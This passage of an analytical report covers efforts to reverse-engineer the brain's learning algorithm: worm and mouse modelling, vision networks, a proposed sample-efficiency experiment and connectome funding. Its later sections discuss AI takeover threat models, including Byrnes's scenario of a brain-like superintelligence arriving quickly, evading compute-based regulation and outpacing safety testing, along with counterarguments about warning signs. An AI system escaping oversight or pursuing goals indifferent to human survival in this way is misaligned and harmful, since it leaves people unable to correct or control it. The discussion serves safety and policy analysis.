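A brain differs from a chip in ways that could make these methods work better. Engineers designed the 6502 to use as few parts as possible, so losing one often stops the whole chip, while a brain usually survives the loss of a neuron. The chip also doesn't learn. Even so, the experiment shows that standard methods can fail, even with complete data, on a system far simpler than a fly's brain. Before relying on a method to find the brain's learning rule, researchers should check that it can find a known rule in an artificial network, as Nayebi's team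 did.

The worm *C. elegans* is a biological test case for reverse-engineering a learning agent. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, after tracing neurons by hand for years. The OpenWorm project began in 2011 to simulate the whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project's simulated worm can crawl, but that learning remains a future goal. A real worm can learn to seek out a smell it associates with food.

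Much of the difficulty in modelling the worm comes from what its wiring diagram omits. Modellers have few measurements of how the worm's neurons respond electrically, so they have to borrow values from other species. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't connect to.

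Progress has been faster lately. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm combines a brain, a body and simple senses, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. But nearly forty years after the first map, researchers are still trying to simulate behaviour that doesn't require learning.

Byrnes could reply that this effort was aimed at the wrong level, because a programmer can already write a one-line rule that associates a smell with food, without knowing how the worm does it. That is a good defence of his general approach, but it also shows how modest its results can be. The rule imitates a behaviour that people have already described, and AI researchers, who know many such rules, need one that they haven't thought of.

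### What worked in vision

Vision is the best example of successful reverse-engineering. In the 2018 MIT essay *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo recalls that for decades neither engineers nor neuroscientists working alone could explain how people recognise objects. The breakthrough came when researchers built artificial networks with several layers, like those in the visual cortex, and trained them on tasks people are good at.

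In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Daniel Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues (2014) compared many artificial networks and found that those better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Their best network predicted about half of the variation that any model could explain in the highest visual area, although they had not fitted its internal layers to brain recordings.

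The researchers succeeded by starting from Marr's level of goals. They chose a task that the visual system needs to perform, gave the network a roughly brain-like structure, and let training determine the details. With this approach, researchers don't have to decide in advance what each neuron does, and they can compare theories by testing each one's network against the same recordings.

However, this success concerns the skill of seeing, not how the brain acquired it. The network learned from labelled photographs, which a young monkey doesn't have. Comparisons with brain scans also haven't clearly distinguished between networks trained by different learning rules. To use the same strategy for learning, researchers would have to compare how networks and animals change during training, including which mistakes they make and how quickly they stop making them.

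### What would count as success?

A principle recovered from a brain should yield a program that learns new tasks from about as much experience as an animal needs, not just one whose activity resembles the brain's. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that mice could learn a route through a complicated maze after finding water only about ten times. A program that needed ten thousand rewards would fail this standard, however well it eventually ran the maze.

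Zador, Richards and colleagues propose a related goal, the "embodied Turing test". A machine passes Turing's original test if it can pass for a person in conversation. To pass the embodied version, an artificial animal would have to behave like a real one in a physical or simulated world. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump between trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and primates.

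The embodied Turing test corrects the original Turing test's emphasis on language by testing physical skills, at which AI still does much worse than at conversation. But an artificial squirrel could pass after billions of simulated falls, which would reveal little about efficient learning. Zador, Richards and colleagues want the tests to include learning new skills and remembering old ones. To show whether AI can learn from as little data as brains do, the tests would also need strict limits on experience and computation.

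A decisive experiment would have to hold prior knowledge, experience and computation equal, so that only the learning algorithm differed. Researchers can't give a mouse and a machine exactly the same prior knowledge, but they can easily give two machines the same prior knowledge and use the mouse as a reference.

1. Researchers raise mice for ten weeks in an enclosure that records what they see, hear and do. Over the next ten weeks, the mice learn a series of unfamiliar mazes. In each maze, arbitrary sounds tell them which way to turn for water, and the code changes from one maze to the next, so they can't have inherited the answer.
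2. The researchers build a virtual copy of the enclosure, the mazes and a mouse's body. They also build one starting network, which includes any reflexes and innate wiring they know about. Every artificial learner begins as an exact copy of it.
3. Three artificial learners each spend twenty simulated weeks there. The first uses the best existing methods, tuned by people who want it to win. The second adds the principle that researchers think they have recovered from the brain. The third has the same additions in a scrambled form, to check that any improvement comes from the principle and not from the extra machinery.
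4. Each learner may use the same number of operations, including those it spends on replay and imagined practice. The researchers then repeat the experiment with ten and a hundred times as much computation.
5. The researchers count how many attempts each learner needs in each new maze. At the end, they test it on the first maze again without further practice.

The computing would be affordable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse's brain takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so simulating twenty weeks would take 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which one H100 could do in two weeks. The learners wouldn't need to store every synapse, which would take more than one chip. Thirty runs of each learner would cost about $60,000 at the price Q Labs' entrants paid for chips, not counting tuning. If scores varied by 20% from run to run, thirty runs would usually be enough to detect a 15% difference.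 The expensive parts would be looking after the mice and building a realistic virtual world.

If the second learner needed far fewer attempts than the other two and came close to the mice, the recovered principle would have passed the test. If the first learner matched the mice, the gap would have come from the prior or the experience, and there would be much less reason to search for a better algorithm, at least for tasks like these. If the second learner needed fewer attempts but used a hundred times more computation, the principle would save data but wouldn't support the idea of a hardware overhang. If all three did badly, either the principle would be wrong or the starting network would lack something mice inherit.

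Researchers could compare the first learner alone with the mice before they have a candidate principle. This would measure the gap in sample efficiency more fairly than most existing comparisons do. But researchers can't learn much from mazes about mathematics or programming, where inherited knowledge helps least. A principle that passed the maze test would next have to improve on the best results in a contest such as BabyLM, using only about as many words as a child encounters.

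### Who is doing the work?

Most of the large projects of 2025 and 2026 produce maps. E11 Bio, a focused research organisation founded in 2021 (Convergent Research, *E11 Bio*), relies on philanthropy and released PRISM in October 2025. Google, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus and their partners produced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The US government's BRAIN Initiative also supports mapping through its CONNECTS programme.

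Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Bock wants to map smaller samples for researchers who have no access to the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). This could suit the study of learning, which depends more on comparing many trained and untrained animals than on having one enormous map.

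Other programmes look for algorithms more directly. The Allen Institute, which led much of MICrONS, has a neural dynamics programme that aims at "revealing the brain's hidden algorithms". The Astera Institute employs Byrnes and has started a project based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work. Marblestone told Patel that Tsao has ideas for vision systems that need less training because they assume from the start that surfaces enclose objects and can hide one another.

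Marblestone estimates that a concentrated effort to map brains would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. It would cover a whole mouse brain, the human hypothalamus and brainstem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts, so that researchers could compare their reward functions. The National Science Foundation has invited proposals for "Tech Labs", which he thinks could help pay for a mouse connectome.

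The foundation also convened the August 2025 workshop that led to the 2026 roadmap by Zador and colleagues. They think a simplified digital copy of a mouse's brain is feasible within five years and would let researchers study how the brain's wiring supports learning. Their goals are a primate brain within ten years and a human brain within twenty. Their five-year goals also include shared tests of continual learning, which AI developers could use long before anyone finishes mapping a mouse's brain.

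## Should the search be pursued, and would success matter?

Whether anyone should spend billions of dollars looking for a better learning algorithm depends on how much the data gap matters and what would happen if somebody closed it. Byrnes, one of the firmest believers that such an algorithm exists, hopes nobody finds it soon.

### Why inefficient training pays

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI companies can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" in training a model because the finished model can serve billions of sessions.

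An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a company wants a model to draft a certain kind of contract. It pays 300 experts $100 an hour for 200 hours each, and spends another $4 million on computing:

300 × 200 × $100 + $4 million = $10 million

A person learns the same job in 100 paid hours at $50 an hour, or $5,000, so training the model, at $10 million, costs 2,000 times as much. But training adds $5 to the cost of each contract if the person drafts 1,000 of them, and only 10 cents if the model drafts 100 million.

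If the person costs $50 per contract and the model costs $1 to run, the company saves $49 each time and recovers its $10 million after about 204,000 contracts. Many kinds of office work are done at least that many times. The 2026 essay on priors also argues that companies could automate jobs quickly even if AI always needed 100 times as much data as people.

### When slow learning is expensive

Patel makes an exception for jobs that keep presenting unfamiliar problems. He counts software engineering among them, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028.

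Suppose a company expects to meet a new kind of problem 500 times and then never again. It wouldn't spend $10 million on training a model for that. A learning algorithm that needed a thousandth of the expert work might change the decision, depending on how much computation it used:

| Training method | Training cost | Uses needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today's method | $10 million | 204,000 |
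| A thousandth of the expert work, ten times the computing | $40 million | 816,000 |
| A thousandth of the expert work, the same computing | $4 million | 82,000 |
| A thousandth of both | $10,000 | 204 |

Only the last method pays for itself within 500 uses. A more data-efficient algorithm could cost more than today's if it needs much more computation. The example leaves out skills that are already cheap to teach because a model can learn them from a page of instructions.

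According to Patel, the companies plan to handle unfamiliar work by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. One reader called this circular, because systems that can't learn as people do would have to work out how people learn. Another replied that a poor learner can still find a better way of learning, though the search may take a lot of resources. Evolution is evidence for the second view, since it was a very wasteful search and it produced brains. The plan could work if AI research consists mostly of tasks that a model can practise in advance.

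### Is sample efficiency a distraction?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on openly available models, thinks the field's interest in sample efficiency leads it in the wrong direction. In a comment on Patel's essay, he compared it to planning a career around fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. He pointed out that AI that learns efficiently isn't necessarily the most useful kind to build just because the brain shows it is possible. He suggested that achieving such efficiency might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods, whereas companies already know how to build models that will have large effects.

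This is good advice for a company deciding what to do next year, but weaker advice for the whole field, and Lambert agreed that fundamental research is needed too. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. That would make experiments much easier, and he thinks good ideas could then become much more valuable than good execution. If so, there will be more reason to look for new ideas about learning as the engineering gets easier.

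Patel's reply was that models this useful without human-like learning make the prospect of models with it "far scarier and wilder". A person who learns a job can pass on the knowledge only slowly. If a million copies of an AI system each learned from a day's work and then combined what they had learned, the system would gain

1,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,700 years of experience per day

Nobody has shown that copies can combine their learning this well, and much of that experience would be repetitive. But a company with such a system would no longer need hundreds of experts for each new skill, because the system could learn on the job. So success would matter even though companies can make money without it.

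### Why Byrnes expects little warning

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that a brain-like algorithm would go from looking unimportant to superintelligence within two years, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a forecast that assumes progress through language models, estimates that crossing that gap would take millions of person-years of work, while Byrnes estimates 0 to 30 person-years.

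Byrnes argues partly from the simplicity of the core algorithm and partly from a difference in how language models and brain-like systems learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this imitation will keep them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess. It would be unimpressive for a long time, and by the time it could do anything that language models can't, most of the hard work would be done. More neurons, higher speed and more training could then make it more capable than people.

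Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that people don't learn mainly by imitation. Children who had no grammatical language around them created one, which a language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't do.

Byrnes expects that training a system from a random starting state to adult-level ability would take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do it. He thinks it would help governments only slightly to know where the large data centres are and what they are running. The important discoveries would come from researchers experimenting with small models and publishing the results, and he thinks governments have almost no chance of regulating such work.

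The speed would also leave little time for safety work. Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to appear before its developers have finished testing the method or sold it to anyone. Tests would also be less informative, because a system that keeps learning could fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later. He believes such a system would not care whether people lived or died unless there were a technical breakthrough. So he hopes the search for the cortex's algorithm fails, at least until researchers have a much better plan for making the result safe.

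Byrnes also objects to the tactics of people who campaign for a pause in AI development. They mostly criticise language models, so researchers trying to replace language models can present themselves as allies. These researchers often describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust. Byrnes thinks they are sincere, but that their work is the most dangerous kind.

### Would limits on computing power still work?

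The 2026 essay on priors reaches the opposite conclusion about regulation. If learning from less data requires more computation, anyone who wants a system that learns like a person will need a lot of hardware, which governments can track. The essay applies this mainly to training. Even a finished system small enough to run on a consumer graphics card probably couldn't improve itself much there, since continual learning also takes a lot of computation.

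How much computation would be enough for regulators to notice? Twenty years of brain activity at Carlsmith's central estimate comes to about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. Q Labs' first entrant paid roughly $1.90 per hour for each H100. At that price, and with the chips running at full speed, a training run would cost:

| Computation needed for a 20-year "upbringing" | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's lowest estimate for the brain | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | $330 |
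| Carlsmith's central estimate | 6.3 × 10²³ | $330,000 |
| A thousand times the central estimate | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | $330 million |

Real training runs would cost more, because chips rarely reach full speed and the first attempts would fail. But Byrnes's worry about regulation would hold even if a gaming card weren't enough, because thousands of companies and universities could afford a run that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A commenter on his essay similarly estimated $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years.

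The essay's minimum of a thousand RTX 4090s is also too low to ensure that limits on computing power would remain effective. At the speed given earlier, those cards do about as much arithmetic as 83 H100s, which many organisations could rent. The limits would remain effective only if the essay's stronger claim is right, that closing the data gap will probably take more computation than the largest systems use today.

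In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a better reason to expect warning. He argued that the first working version of a new method would be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. That amount, shown in the last row of the table, is slightly more than the estimate for training Grok 4, and few organisations could afford it. Greenblatt expects somebody with a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

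He also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that such programs needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human's level at Go to far above the best player's. Earlier chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of today's language models, yet they still took years to develop.

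Byrnes replied that a half-finished brain-like system would be worse than a language model, so nobody would count it as a warning. Another commenter objected that evolution improves animals in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared, and a copy with only some of the parts should be useful too. But another reader pointed out that people who copy a finished machine, such as a steam engine, may not add the parts in the order its inventors did, so the copy might not run until the last part is in place.

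Evolution took a gradual route, so one exists, but researchers may not follow it. Greenblatt's argument is still the stronger one, because companies with large clusters have good reason to try a promising method before it is efficient. Nearly every method in this report that learns from less data at first needed a lot of compute or worked only on small problems. Monitoring large data centres would then give governments some warning, but it would stop being enough once other researchers reduced the compute the method needs.

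### The case for studying the reward system

Researchers can learn about the brain without looking for the cortex's learning algorithm. Byrnes studies the steering part of the brain, which provides innate drives and rewards, because he thinks a brain-like AI will need something similar. If its developers choose the rewards badly, a better learning algorithm will only make the AI better at pursuing the wrong goals.

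In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone suggests finding out how the human brain produces friendliness and a wish to help. Researchers could compare the reward circuits of related species with different social instincts, then look for a design that would give an AI similar motives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has already identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

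But a mouse that wants company doesn't necessarily treat its companions well, and people with normal social instincts can be cruel, so copying human rewards would not be enough to make an AI safe. Marblestone warns against overselling the idea, since the brain's methods might not work for a superintelligence. He also accepts that if language models turn out to be sufficient, this theory of the brain will contribute little to AI safety.

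The medical argument doesn't depend on which kind of AI succeeds. Marblestone suggests that addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder may arise when the brain's internal teaching signals are stuck or badly adjusted. He doesn't offer a treatment, but a map of the circuits would help researchers test this hypothesis.

Funders can therefore support some of this work without supporting all of it. A map of the human hypothalamus and brainstem would mostly help researchers who study motives and mental illness. A detailed map of the cortex, combined with recordings of animals as they learn, would also help people looking for the learning algorithm. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, because a map of a whole mouse brain covers both parts and cheaper mapping methods help both. But if Byrnes is even partly right, it makes sense to study the reward system first.

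The two sides of the safety dispute already agree on much of this. The 2026 essay also urges safety researchers to pay more attention to reward functions and to systems that plan inside learned models, before companies use such systems widely.

### What the forecasts of November 2026 change

AI companies may get much more capable systems before anyone has a useful map of a mammal's brain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

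Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that AI itself now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In their model's most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. Extending several recent trends gave them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these methods aren't independent, since most rely on recent data about the same company, including staff reports of how much AI helps them.

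Other forecasters disagree more about the date than about the direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gives more than a 50% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla constants, puts that chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

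Patel has changed his mind about how soon the data gap will matter. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030, because AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and compress a great deal of progress into a single year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says models are less productive at work because they lack certain learning abilities, but he now thinks automated researchers may not need those abilities themselves.

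Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never reach superintelligence and that everyone would find out "quite soon". If companies replace their best researchers with language models in 2027, as forecast, his view of what such models can do will look wrong. He could reply that speeding up today's methods isn't the same as finding a new one. But faster research could shorten the search for the algorithm he fears. His estimate of 5 to 25 years assumed that language models would be no more than useful tools.

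The 2026 essay's view fits the forecast more easily. If the missing pieces are mostly familiar, automated researchers with plenty of chips could put them together, and the companies that own the chips would do so first. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is much more practical if only a few companies matter. On Byrnes's account, a pause on large training runs would not cover the small experiments that worry him most. Lambert would expect the acceleration to produce better-engineered models of much the same kind.

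The forecasts also affect the value of mapping brains. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, the digital mouse and primate brains that Zador and colleagues are aiming for will probably come too late to supply the missing algorithm or guide the first superintelligence's motives. They would matter much more if progress through language models slows. By Erdil's figures, there is about an 80% chance that AI won't surpass every human expert through language models before 2029, so it is reasonable to keep preparing for a slower future. But research that could improve AI's motives within a year or two deserves priority over maps that will take ten years.
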